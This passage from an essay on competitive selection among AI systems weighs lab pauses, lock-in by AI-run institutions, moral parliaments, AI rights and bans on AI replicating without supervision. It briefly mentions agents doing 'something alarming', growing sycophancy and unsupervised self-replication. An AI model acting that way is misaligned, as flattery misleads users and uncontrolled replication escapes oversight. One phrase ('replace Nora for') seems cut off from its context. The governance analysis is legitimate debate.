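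The pauses are evidence that some restraint is possible under competition. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly paused after their own agents had done something alarming, and developers already have reason to correct such visible faults. They didn't pause over a gradual change such as growing sycophancy, and a firm seems unlikely to do so alone. A pause also only delays selection unless developers use the time to change what they select for. None of these pledges would stop anyone from copying or modifying the open-weight models already released.

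### What stopping selection could cost

Many groups would want to seize an authority strong enough to control which AIs spread. Hendrycks warns that a repressive regime could build its own values into AI, use AI to watch the public, and become almost impossible to remove. Even a well-meaning authority could preserve the moral mistakes of its time. He points out that if advanced AI had arrived in the 1960s, its objectives would have reflected the racism and sexism of that period, and that our own norms probably have flaws we can't see yet.

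Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, explain why such mistakes could last much longer than before. Human institutions change partly because their members die and successors reinterpret the rules. An institution run by AIs could store its founding values without error, keep copies of the AIs that first interpreted them, and consult those copies whenever a later version seemed to have drifted. They argue that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or far longer. Much the same tools would protect good values from drift, so anyone who uses them has to be confident that the values are right or leave a way to change them.

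Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for several moral theories and follows the deals they reach. If people thought utilitarianism was 40% likely to be true, it would get 40% of the delegates. This would make it harder for one theory to dominate, but someone would still have to choose the theories and update each theory's share of delegates.

Hanson objects to global control for a different reason. He has argued on his blog that large organisations and software systems grow rigid as they age, and that competition deals with this by replacing them. A world government would have no competitor to replace it. It might also forbid people to settle other stars, because it couldn't control them once they had left. The objection is serious. But competition replaces a rigid institution only when rigidity puts it at a disadvantage, and it may replace Nora for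 the same reason.

The worse uncontrolled competition would be, the more risk of a bad singleton is worth accepting. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that unchecked locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%. If so, a singleton that prevented the whole loss but had a 20% chance of making the future worthless would be no improvement. Someone who expects competition to eliminate nearly all value should accept a much larger risk.

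AIs may also have interests at stake. Hendrycks advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs spread. He also advises against building AIs that can suffer. Withholding rights is much easier to accept if AIs can't suffer, but nobody has a reliable way to tell whether they can.

A narrower authority would avoid some of these problems. It could forbid AIs from replicating without supervision but let people breed them for different purposes, so it wouldn't have to decide which values are best. It would still have to enforce the rule. Inspectors can do this by watching a few hundred buildings as long as a capable AI needs a data centre, but they would have to watch people's homes if one could run on a television box.
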